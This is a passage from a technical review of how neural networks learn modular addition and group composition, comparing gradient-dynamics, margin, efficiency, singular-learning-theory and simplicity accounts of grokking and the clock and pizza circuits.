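The second stage lasts until about step 10,000. The loss gradient keeps enlarging the leading frequency while weight decay removes the others, and the loss on unseen pairs falls sharply. After that, weight decay dominates because the gradient is very small. The weights shrink and the last errors slowly disappear.

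This account is based on measurements of one kind of network, and no theorem supports it. It also differs from the account by Nanda and colleagues, in which the clock's frequencies played no part during the first 1,400 passes. In the network that He and colleagues trained, the leading frequencies were already growing during memorization. That network had a single hidden layer and saw 75 percent of a small table, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on 30 percent of a much larger table, so both descriptions may be right.

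Other researchers describe grokking as a change from lazy to rich training, which fits the sudden change in features that Mohamadi and colleagues measured. Tian (2025) proposes three stages that combine the two ideas: training is lazy at first, then neurons learn features independently, and finally they interact.

### Alternating gradient flows

The lottery explains which frequency a neuron settles on, but not what happens once some neurons have grown large enough to change the network's answers. Kunin and colleagues developed a method for this later period that divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are too small to affect the answers, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps.

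1. Each dormant neuron independently changes the proportions of its weights to increase its utility, which measures how well its output matches the errors that the active neurons still make. Its weights also grow, at a rate that depends on the utility. The loss stays on a plateau until one of the dormant neurons reaches a norm of 1 and becomes active.
2. The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. The loss drops suddenly, and the network reaches another saddle. The remaining errors define a new utility for the neurons that are still dormant.

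The steps repeat until no neurons are left or the loss can't fall any further. An active neuron can also shrink to almost nothing and become dormant again.

To test this on modular addition, Kunin and colleagues avoided one-hot inputs, because every frequency in them is equally strong and the theory doesn't predict which should come first. They instead represented each number a by shifting a template, a fixed list of 20 numbers, by a places. The network had to produce the template shifted by a + b places, modulo 20. They built the template from three cosine waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5.

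The maximum utility at a frequency is proportional to the cube of its strength, so the maximum utilities for the three frequencies are in the ratio 64:8:1. The theory therefore predicts that the network will learn frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. It also predicts that the loss at each plateau will equal the sum of the squared strengths of the frequencies not yet learned, divided by p. The loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, and finally to zero.

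A squaring network with 18 neurons closely followed these predictions. Its outputs first resembled a single wave, then became more accurate as the other two waves appeared. By the end, the neurons had formed one group for each frequency, with their phases spread out. The theory requires six neurons for each frequency, so 18 is enough for all three.

A component with half the strength takes about eight times as long to activate a neuron of the same starting size. The actual wait can be shorter, because dormant neurons keep growing during earlier steps. Kunin and colleagues give only a lower limit for each waiting time. They also assume that all the neurons for a frequency activate together, even though neurons activate one at a time in their general method.

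Their claim that a neuron's utility has no local maximum except at the strongest frequency seems too strong. Suppose a neuron has all its weight at frequency 3, and frequency 1 is twice as strong. Moving 1 percent of the neuron's squared norm to frequency 1 still lowers its utility by about 0.7 percent. Each frequency therefore has its own local maximum, as the lottery requires. The predicted order still makes sense, because in this example a neuron moves toward frequency 1 once it has more than about 1.5 percent of its squared norm there, and neurons at weaker frequencies take longer to activate anyway.

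The same two steps reproduce the order of learning in linear networks and describe how a simplified transformer learns linear regression from examples in its input. The transformer's attention heads learn the directions in which the data vary, starting with the direction of greatest variation. Kunin and colleagues prove that their method matches gradient flow exactly for one simple kind of linear network as the starting weights shrink to zero, but there is no general proof yet. The method covers only networks with one hidden layer. Many real loss curves also have no visible steps, although a smooth curve could be the sum of many small steps.

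### Longer sequences and other groups

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, apply the method to any finite group and to sequences of k elements. The network receives the elements in order and has to output the result of combining them all. Its neurons use a polynomial of degree k, and it learns one irreducible representation at a time. The next one is whichever remaining representation has the largest value of

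S^(k+1) / (C·d)^((k−1)/2)

S measures how strongly the representation appears in the input encoding, d is the representation's dimension, and C is 1 if the representation is real and 2 otherwise. For modular addition, this rule again predicts that the network learns the strongest frequency first.

With one-hot inputs, S is the same for every representation, so the network learns low-dimensional representations first. In S3, for sequences of two elements (k = 2), the value is 1 for the sign representation and 0.71 for the standard representation. For sequences of five, the standard representation's value falls to 0.25. Marchetti and colleagues conclude that networks learn representations from low to high dimension, as Chughtai and colleagues had suspected, and that the effect was hard to see because all the earlier experiments combined only two elements.

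The proof shows that (k+1)·2^(k−1) neurons per frequency are enough for modular addition with k inputs. At p = 47, this comes to 138 neurons for two inputs, 368 for three and 920 for four, compared with 2,944 for four inputs in the theorem of Li and colleagues. The number still grows exponentially with sequence length, which Marchetti and colleagues show is unavoidable in general with one hidden layer. In 2,205 training runs on modular addition, the width needed for near-perfect learning roughly followed the formula. Narrower networks often learned partial solutions, and their training was sometimes unstable.

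A network can avoid needing exponentially many neurons by combining a few elements at a time. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries its hidden activity forward, can keep a running result. Combining k elements this way takes k − 1 steps, but the network's width doesn't depend on k. A deep network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, so eight elements need three rounds. Marchetti and colleagues construct weights for both designs but don't prove that training finds them. They report that a trained recurrent network learned representations one at a time, and that the weights carrying its activity forward mostly kept different representations separate, as in their construction.

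*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to two elements and one-hot inputs. It proves that, for any finite group, each neuron converges with probability one over the random initialization to a single non-trivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if the representation isn't real. For a real representation, the weights approach the form that follows from the margin argument and that Wu and colleagues found in trained ReLU networks, although the proof doesn't restrict the vectors to a finite set of corners.

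The proof shows that training adjusts each neuron's weights to increase the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. The weights could stop changing at other points, but these are either saddles or points that a random start reaches with probability zero. The result holds even for groups such as S6, where the condition in Morwani and colleagues' theorem fails. For commutative groups, in which order doesn't matter, He and colleagues also prove that a given neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial representation. When they trained 1,024 neurons on a group of 15 elements, the neurons split about equally among the seven available frequencies.

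The proof uses an unusual two-stage training procedure. In the first stage, each of a neuron's three weight vectors keeps a fixed norm and only its direction changes. In the second, the directions stay fixed while the neuron's overall scale grows. The proof also replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate only while the scores are small. Over any fixed length of time, the true training path stays close to the approximate one if the scores start small enough, but the theorem is about the limit of infinite time.

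### Where the dynamics agree with the margin account

These results rest on different assumptions, and none fully covers the ordinary case of a network trained with weight decay on part of the table.

| Source | Loss | Starting weights | Width | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues (margin theorem) | Cross-entropy with a vanishing L2,3 penalty | Not considered | At least 4(p − 1) | Complete table |
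| He and colleagues, modular addition | Cross-entropy | Tiny; one frequency per neuron, or several of equal strength | Finite; wider networks need smaller weights | Complete table |
| Kunin and colleagues | Squared error | Close to zero | At least 3p for all frequencies | Complete table, adjustable encoding |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Squared error | Close to zero | Exponential in sequence length | Every sequence of length k |
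| He and colleagues, all finite groups | Cross-entropy, approximated for small scores | Random proportions, small scores | Any, for the result on single neurons | Complete table |

None of these theorems establishes how much of the table a network needs before it can form the right features. Tian (2025) gives scaling laws for how the emergence of features in group arithmetic depends on quantities such as the size of the problem.

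The margin account and the dynamics give the same form for each neuron. When all the scores are close to zero, as they are early in training, cross-entropy equals a constant minus the average gap between the right answer's score and the average score. The network is then optimizing the same average over the whole table that Morwani and colleagues used in place of the worst example to solve the margin problem. For one-hot inputs, the highest utility that Kunin and colleagues find for a neuron of norm 1 is √(2/27)/p^1.5, exactly (p − 1)/p times the largest margin in the theorem. The factor appears only because the utility calculation averages over all the answers and the margin calculation averages over the wrong ones.

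The dynamics also explain why each neuron has a single frequency better than the margin argument does. The margin argument requires a vanishing penalty on an unusual norm and training that gets close to the lowest penalized loss. In the dynamics, each neuron settles on one frequency early, without any penalty. Under the assumptions of the general group proof, a random start also almost never leads to the inferior stationary points described earlier, such as a network in which most neurons have zero weights, which helps explain why training avoids them.

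Every frequency appears under the margin theorem because the best network needs all of them, and under the lottery account because there are many neurons and each settles independently. With 512 neurons and eleven frequencies, the lottery would give each frequency about 47 neurons, give or take six or seven. The margin theorem requires at least 88 neurons for p = 23, an average of eight per frequency. But if neurons settle independently, about 94 percent of networks of that size would have at least one frequency with fewer than the six neurons that Kunin and colleagues' construction uses. Near the minimum width, training may therefore often fall short of the largest margin, unless neurons change frequency later. An experiment at this width could separate the two accounts. Another test would be to increase one frequency in a neuron's starting weights. The lottery account predicts that this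 can change the frequency the neuron learns, while the margin theorem makes no prediction about this.

The dynamics also predict the order of learning in S3, which the margin proof does not. Marchetti and colleagues' rule favours the sign representation by about 40 percent, the same amount as the plain average in the margin proof, and so predicts that the network learns it first.

The rule fits some of Chughtai and colleagues' results for S5. Their networks usually learned the sign representation, which has dimension 1, and never the six-dimensional one. But the networks also strongly preferred the standard representation to its product with the sign, and the rule gives these two the same value because both are real and have dimension 4. Circuit size remains the better explanation for that preference.

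The lottery also doesn't explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of its 56 frequencies. If its 512 neurons had each settled on a frequency independently, nearly all 56 should have appeared. But every neuron in a transformer receives the numbers through the same first weight matrix, so a frequency that is weak in that matrix is weak for all of them.

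## Rival selection principles: efficiency, volume and simplicity

The margin theorem and the gradient-flow results each cover a narrow class of small networks. Three looser ideas are meant to apply to almost any network. Training might produce a particular circuit because it needs smaller weights, occupies more of the space of low-loss weights, or computes a simpler function than the alternatives.

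### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines a circuit's efficiency as how large a score it produces for a given weight norm. Once a network gets every training example right, larger scores still lower the loss, but weight decay shrinks the weights that produce them. When these two effects balance, the more efficient circuit ends up stronger. If a network's generalizing circuit is more efficient than its memorizing circuit but slower to learn, the network first memorizes and later shifts its norm to the generalizing circuit.

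Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all examples and the other correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent could change only how strongly each table contributed. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, its contribution never grew. When both contributions could grow at the same speed, the loss on unseen examples fell without a delay. So efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up using, and learning speed determines how long that takes. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that changing the scale of the starting weights can switch a network between grokking and steady learning, even with the same data, architecture and regularization.

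The theory's main prediction is that memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store every new example, while a generalizing circuit stays equally efficient because it already gets new examples right.

For p = 113, the squaring network from the margin theorem has such a crossover at about 13 percent of the pairs. The figures below are the L2,3 norms needed for a gap of 10 on every training pair, both for the lookup table with two neurons per pair and for the best clock network.

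| Training pairs | Norm of lookup table | Norm of clock network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.5 | 35.2 |
| 1,000 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| 1,680 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| 3,831 (30 percent of the table) | 46.3 | 35.2 |

Varma and colleagues tested the prediction on one-layer transformers, also with p = 113. They measured memorization alone by training networks on random answers, which have no pattern to generalize. To measure the clock alone, they used large training sets and kept only the networks in which the clock's frequencies accounted for over 95 percent of the size of the scores. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce a given score as the training set grew, while the clock networks did not. But results varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the clock networks.

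They then trained a network on the complete table until it had learned the rule, and continued training it on a subset. If the subset was below the critical size, the network lost the rule and its accuracy on the omitted pairs fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was sharp and hardly moved when they changed the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, since weight decay penalizes both circuits. This is strong evidence because the network already had a working clock that fit every remaining example, so it would not have changed if networks simply kept whatever works.

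Near the critical size, the two circuits might also coexist in the network. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, 83 percent in one example. This outcome is compatible with the theory but does not follow from it. Varma and colleagues chose these sizes to be slightly above their estimate of the critical size, so the crossover at 1,680 pairs in the squaring network is surprisingly close to that estimate. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation uses a different network and norm.

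Efficiency is closely related to normalized margin. In a homogeneous network, both compare scores with the size of the weights. They rank two circuits the same way if each circuit gives every training example the same gap between the right and wrong answers' scores, and its right-answer scores grow in proportion to that gap. But the margin depends only on the worst example, and we can calculate it for weights that no network has learned. Varma and colleagues measured efficiency in trained networks. This let them study transformers, but they had to know which circuit to look for.

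Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in the million-step division run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their efficiency explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay, citing Lyu and Li's result on margins. This would explain why weaker weight decay lengthens the delay without always preventing grokking, but the efficiency explanation would then depend on margin maximization to cover these cases.

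Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on S5 learn the standard representation more often than its product with the sign representation, even though the product is more efficient. This finding is harder to explain by efficiency, which seems to select between circuits only after training has formed them. Varma and colleagues leave open how random initialization and efficiency together determine which circuit gradient descent finds.

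### Volume and the local learning coefficient

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights. Instead of following gradients, it raises or lowers each probability according to how well those weights fit the data. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. A region of weight space can have a high posterior probability because its best weights fit very well, or because a large part of it fits fairly well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this tradeoff for models such as neural networks, in which many different weights give the same outputs.

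The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a measure of complexity for deep networks. For weights at a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

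*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100, so λ = 1. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, it divides the area by only 10, so λ = 1/2. For w₁²w₂⁴, it divides the area by about three, and λ = 1/4. A low λ means the weights can move a long way in some directions with little effect on the loss.

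With n training examples, a region's probability is roughly e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), where L is its lowest average loss. Of two solutions with the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient λ is therefore more probable, and increasingly so as n grows. With 1,000 examples and coefficients that differ by 5, it is about 10¹⁵ times more probable, ignoring smaller factors.

The coefficient measures how quickly the region of nearly correct weights shrinks as the allowed error falls, not how wide that region is, though people often describe this as a preference for wide basins. In the toy network that multiplies its input by 4, every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 4 has λ = 1/2, because these pairs form a curve of perfect solutions. The strip of nearly correct weights around that curve is about 1.5 times wider at 2 and 2 than at 1 and 4, but it narrows at the same rate at both. The coefficient alone therefore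 can't explain why training ends at 2 and 2. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the local volume itself, which would include the difference in width.

Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate it by taking many small noisy gradient steps from the trained weights, while keeping the weights close to those values, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The average rise is smaller when the loss stays flat in more directions.

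Hoogland and colleagues used this estimate to follow a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing, and only then looked for changes inside the network. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common longer sequences. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, which continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. The researchers found no important change in the last stage.

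This is good evidence that the coefficient can reveal a new circuit before anyone knows what the circuit does. It doesn't show that a low coefficient caused the circuit to form, and Hoogland and colleagues leave that question open. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) extends the approach to individual attention heads. It reports that first-layer heads memorized simple word sequences and later forgot some of them, as they began to support second-layer heads specializing in more complex patterns, such as nested brackets.

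Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured the coefficient for modular addition. They trained squaring networks with 1,024 neurons on part of the addition table modulo 53, from 100 random starts. The estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply and training accuracy barely changed. The coefficient kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off. The estimate uses only the training pairs, so the change in accuracy on unseen pairs could be detected without testing on them.

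Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the coefficient, but these don't explain why it falls. For a network with K neurons that memorizes using fixed random features, the coefficient is at most pK/2, which is 27,136 in this experiment. For a network that has learned features, the formula gives K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896, about three times as much. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the first formula treats only the output weights as adjustable, while the second counts all the weights, subtracts one per neuron for rescaling, and halves the result. The second formula also assumes a generic solution and doesn't depend on the features being sinusoids. Fewer distinct neurons in the trained network would lower the value, but Cullen and colleagues found that the final coefficient kept increasing in proportion to the network's width.

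A more basic doubt is whether any of this applies to ordinary training. Singular learning theory describes how the posterior changes as the number of examples grows, but a network groks while its training set stays the same. Gradient descent also follows a single path from one random start, which the posterior does not describe. Cullen and colleagues reply that gradient descent on small batches is noisy, and that earlier research found it can behave approximately like sampling from a posterior. Hoogland and colleagues add that in small autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them, Bayesian inference and gradient descent both jump between ways of encoding the data. Both teams say the general connection between the two processes remains unproven.

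The approximation clearly fails when the order of learning changes the final features, as in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, because a posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data. It is also hard to reconcile with the stages of training in which the coefficient falls. In the theory's usual examples, more data moves the posterior towards solutions with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. A lower coefficient at the same loss would also raise a region's probability, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no existing theory fully accounts for these stages.

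### Simple functions

A preference for simplicity might exist before training starts. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 1 or −1, and outputs "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is positive, and "no" otherwise. If its two weights and the constant are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the neuron always outputs "yes" with a probability of 10.8 percent, and it copies the first input with the same probability. Each function that outputs "yes" for just one of the four input combinations, such as both inputs being 1, has a probability of 4.4 percent.

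Larger networks have a much stronger bias. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew random weights for networks with seven binary inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) ways to answer yes or no to the 128 possible inputs. Some of these functions came up repeatedly, which would almost never happen if all of them were equally likely. The repeated functions were simple, in that a compression program could make their lists of answers very short.

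Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues then asked in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020) whether training preserves this bias. They compared how often training produced a particular function with the probability that random weights compute that function, given that the weights fit the training data. The two were closely correlated across several architectures and datasets, which is some of the best evidence that gradient descent can resemble Bayesian sampling. However, they estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which correspond to infinitely wide networks whose features don't change during training. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that such networks can't learn modular addition from a small share of the addition table, so the correlation may not hold for tasks that require new features.

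In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues varied how strongly networks favor simple functions by changing the spread of their random weights. A wider spread can make a network chaotic, so that similar inputs give very different outputs, and weaken its preference for simple functions. They accurately predicted what trained networks learned on yes-or-no tasks by combining this preference with how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

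In modular addition, one-hot inputs treat all symbols alike, so a random network is exactly as likely to compute the addition table as the same table with its symbols renamed. For p = 113 there are about 2 × 10¹⁸² such tables. Describing a typical one takes about 600 bits more than describing ordinary addition, because the description has to include the new names. A measure of simplicity based on description length must therefore ignore the names of the symbols to match these probabilities. The network can still learn ordinary addition once it has seen enough of the table, because the training pairs rule out nearly all the renamed versions.

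Even with a suitable definition of simplicity, a preference for simple functions doesn't determine which circuit a network learns. The clock, a lookup table and the method of adding and then subtracting all compute the same function on the complete table, so the preference can't favour any of them. It could explain why a network trained on 30 percent of the table gets the rest right, but not why it uses sinusoids.

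We could try to tell the circuits apart by comparing all their scores as well as their final answers. The clock's scores follow a cosine, while the scores from adding and subtracting follow a parabola. But this only helps when the scores differ, and in the toy network 1 and 4 produce exactly the same output as 2 and 2.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

A possible remedy is to apply the preference for simplicity to the method a network uses. In January 2026, Zach Furman argued that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. He defines a program as a computation made of simple pieces, each handling only a few inputs. Under this definition, a lookup table and a clock are different programs even when they give the same answers.

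The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly. Furman proposes that gradient descent does something similar by a very different method. As direct evidence, he cites circuits such as the clock and an image classifier's dog-head detector, which combines earlier detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. He also points out that the same network can memorize images with random labels and yet generalize well from correct ones. A search for the simplest program would behave this way, because random labels have no short explanation.

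An obvious objection is that researchers rarely find circuits this clean. Furman replies that they may be looking at the wrong level, like someone trying to understand a video game by examining single transistors. That could be true, but the reply makes the hypothesis hard to test. If tidy circuits count as evidence for the hypothesis but untidy ones are blamed on the tools, looking inside networks can never refute it.

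Furman acknowledges two larger gaps. The first is that programs are discrete while weights vary continuously, so we can gradually turn a network that runs one program into a network that runs another without crossing a clear boundary. He thinks singular learning theory might help, because neurons that never become active let a large network behave like a smaller one. The second is that gradient descent only uses information about nearby weights, and nobody has shown why it would find short programs. For grokking, Furman attributes the preference for the clock to weight decay, an explanation closer to efficiency than to program length.

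Researchers have to use stand-ins for program length. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), which studies the four arithmetic operations modulo 97, discusses compression-based measures alongside singular learning theory. Until someone defines the length of the program in a set of weights, researchers can't use the hypothesis to rank two circuits that nobody has trained.

### Predicting sinusoids in advance

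In 2021, before anyone had looked inside these networks, a researcher could not have predicted how they would add by assuming a preference for simple functions. Assuming a preference for short programs or small circuits would probably have led to the wrong prediction, since adding and subtracting takes fewer neurons than even the single-frequency clock that Morwani and colleagues constructed.

Volume would not have helped the researcher much either. They would have needed the local learning coefficient of every possible solution, and the formula from Cullen and colleagues depends only on p and the number of neurons. The formula favours circuits with fewer distinct neurons, but it gives the same value for sinusoids as for any other generic weights.

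A short calculation based on efficiency could have ruled out the method of adding and subtracting, which needs enormous output weights to produce a small gap. To predict sinusoids, a researcher would have had to look for the most efficient weights of all, which amounts to maximizing the margin, instead of comparing known circuits. Even then, the proof would have covered only networks with squaring activations, under an unusual norm. Wei and colleagues had published the necessary theorem about margins in 2018, so the prediction was possible, but Morwani and colleagues worked out the proof only after Nanda and colleagues had found the sinusoids.

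## How much the circuit depends on architecture

The proofs about modular addition mostly concern networks with one hidden layer and neurons that square their input, because these make the calculations tractable. If a modest change in architecture led to a different circuit, the proofs would explain little beyond the networks they cover. So we need to know whether different networks learn the same circuit, and the answer depends on what we count as the same circuit.

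Networks share features if they encode the same properties of the input, such as sinusoids of a and b. They share an algorithm if they also combine those features by the same steps. By the strictest standard, they must share weights up to symmetry, so that changes that make no difference to the task, such as reordering the neurons, turn one network's weights into the other's. Some ways of renaming the numbers also count as symmetries. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo p preserves addition, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), and turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 3. Circuits that differ only in this way are the same even by the strictest standard, but circuits with several frequencies may not be. For p = 113, multiplying by 3 turns the frequencies 1 and 2 into 3 and 6, but no multiplication turns them into 1 and 3.

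### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One was standard. In the other, they fixed the attention weights so that both numbers always counted equally. With fixed weights, attention can't do the multiplication that the clock requires, only addition. The two networks they examined most closely both placed the numbers on circles, one for each frequency. But the network with fixed attention combined the points on each circle by a different method, which Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm:

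1. Each number becomes a point on a circle, as in the clock. The point for a is (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w is 2πk/p.
2. The network averages the points for a and b. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. Neurons take absolute values of combinations of the midpoint's coordinates. From these they build approximations of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)) and of the same expression with a sine in place of the last cosine.
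4. The output weights compare the result with each candidate answer c, as in the clock. The score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre on the difference. The direction is half the angle that a clock hand would reach, so pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For p = 7 and k = 1, four of the pairs whose answer is 2 are (1, 1) and (0, 2), with midpoints at 51 degrees, and (5, 4) and (3, 6), with midpoints at 231 degrees. All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest that line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

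To find the right line, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network also has to double the angle, and it can approximate this with |cos t| − |sin t|, which never differs from cos 2t by more than about 0.17. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues write down gives the correct answer, 2, a score of 0.81, and gives its neighbours 1 and 3 scores of 0.53 and 0.47. Their trained network used a more complicated combination of absolute values.

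For 3 + 6, the right answer scores only 0.20, because 3 and 6 lie nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. On a 12-hour circle, the midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all fall exactly at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums. Using several circles with different frequencies helps. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

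The pizza network used three more circles, at double the frequencies of the main ones, to correct its scores for pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circles. At the doubled frequency, the factor in front of the midpoint is cos(w(a − b)), which is close to −1 for exactly these pairs. Subtracting this midpoint from the scores therefore corrects them for nearly opposite pairs, but adds error for numbers that are close together.

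### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in the network with fixed attention and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation and the clock formula for about 75 percent. They also defined two measures to classify large numbers of networks automatically.

Distance irrelevance measures how little a network's score for the right answer depends on a − b, which affects the score in the pizza but not in the clock. It equals the average spread of scores among pairs with the same difference, taken over all differences, divided by the spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

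Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The two responses are identical if the later layers receive only the sum of the vectors. Gradient symmetricity was 99 percent with fixed attention and 33 percent with standard attention. A high value rules out the clock but doesn't establish the pizza, because any network that adds the vectors first will have a high value, whatever it computes from the sum. Zhong and colleagues therefore use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network implements the pizza.

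Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and learned attention in different proportions. At a width of 128, networks switched from the pizza to the clock fairly abruptly as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers, which then handle longer vectors, while each attention weight remains a single number. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them, and nobody has derived the boundary from a selection principle.

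These results cover only networks with clearly circular features. Among the transformers that learned the task, 34 percent of those with one layer passed the test for circles, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The test requires each of the four main directions of variation in the number vectors to be almost a pure wave, but two equally strong frequencies can blend in those directions, so some rejected networks may still have used sinusoids. Others arranged the numbers roughly along a line, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used.

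### One template for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if an answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, which is an evenly spaced set of candidates, and the two cosets share only one candidate.

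A prime modulus has no such cosets. McCracken and colleagues instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. A neuron that computes a sinusoid is active on one stretch of its circle, and combining several frequencies identifies the answer.

The number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, the theorem guarantees at least a 50% chance that the average of four random frequencies has a gap above 0.1 between the right answer and every wrong one. With a single frequency, the gap to the closest wrong answer is 0.0015. For a modulus 113 times as large, eight frequencies are enough for the same guarantee.

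McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers and with fixed attention, learned attention or none. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input to ReLU was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy intact across most training settings, although later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. For the composite modulus 66, networks more often learned frequencies that produce exact cosets. Similar features appear in a very different design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network that generates images by removing noise also forms products of sinusoids when it adds numbers presented as pictures.

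This is good evidence for shared features but weaker evidence for a shared algorithm. Every sinusoid is positive on some stretch of its circle, so any neuron that computes one will fit the template. The template also doesn't specify how the network combines a with b, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ.

Architecture also changes how many frequencies a network learns, which is more useful for explaining the circuit's origin. ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned all the frequencies. When McCracken and colleagues added a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding (a first weight matrix that turns each number into a vector that all the neurons use), the networks learned only a handful. All of these networks were trained with an ordinary L2 penalty, so the choice of norm probably doesn't explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied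 learned only five. A shared embedding could still explain it, but not why a second hidden layer has the same effect, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why this happens.

### Equal or independent phases

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the division into clocks and pizzas. It starts from a first-layer neuron whose total is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + θ). If φ = θ in every neuron, the totals at one frequency depend on two numbers, the coordinates of the midpoint, so plotting them for all pairs (a, b) gives a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the totals depend on four numbers, the coordinates of both original points, and the plot is a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

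The phases also determine the scores. Suppose each neuron's output phase is φ + θ, as the margin theorem requires, and average over many ReLU neurons whose phases are evenly spread:

| | Equal input phases | Independent input phases |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the neurons' totals | Disc | Torus |
| Average score of answer c | 0.212 · \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) | 0.135 · cos(w(a + b − c)) |

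Networks with equal phases produce exactly the pizza's formula, and networks with independent phases produce exactly the clock's, even though neither kind multiplies anything in its attention layer. Wang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with independent phases gets any given sum right with probability approaching one as the network gets wider. High distance irrelevance therefore isn't enough to identify a clock.

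Architecture limits which phases are possible. If a network adds the vectors for a and b before they reach any neuron, both numbers have the same weights, so the phases must be equal. If it places the vectors side by side, the phases can differ. The margin argument suggests that such a network should learn independent phases, because the margin depends on the worst example. At p = 59, the pair closest to opposite on a given circle scores about 24 times higher with independent phases than with equal ones.

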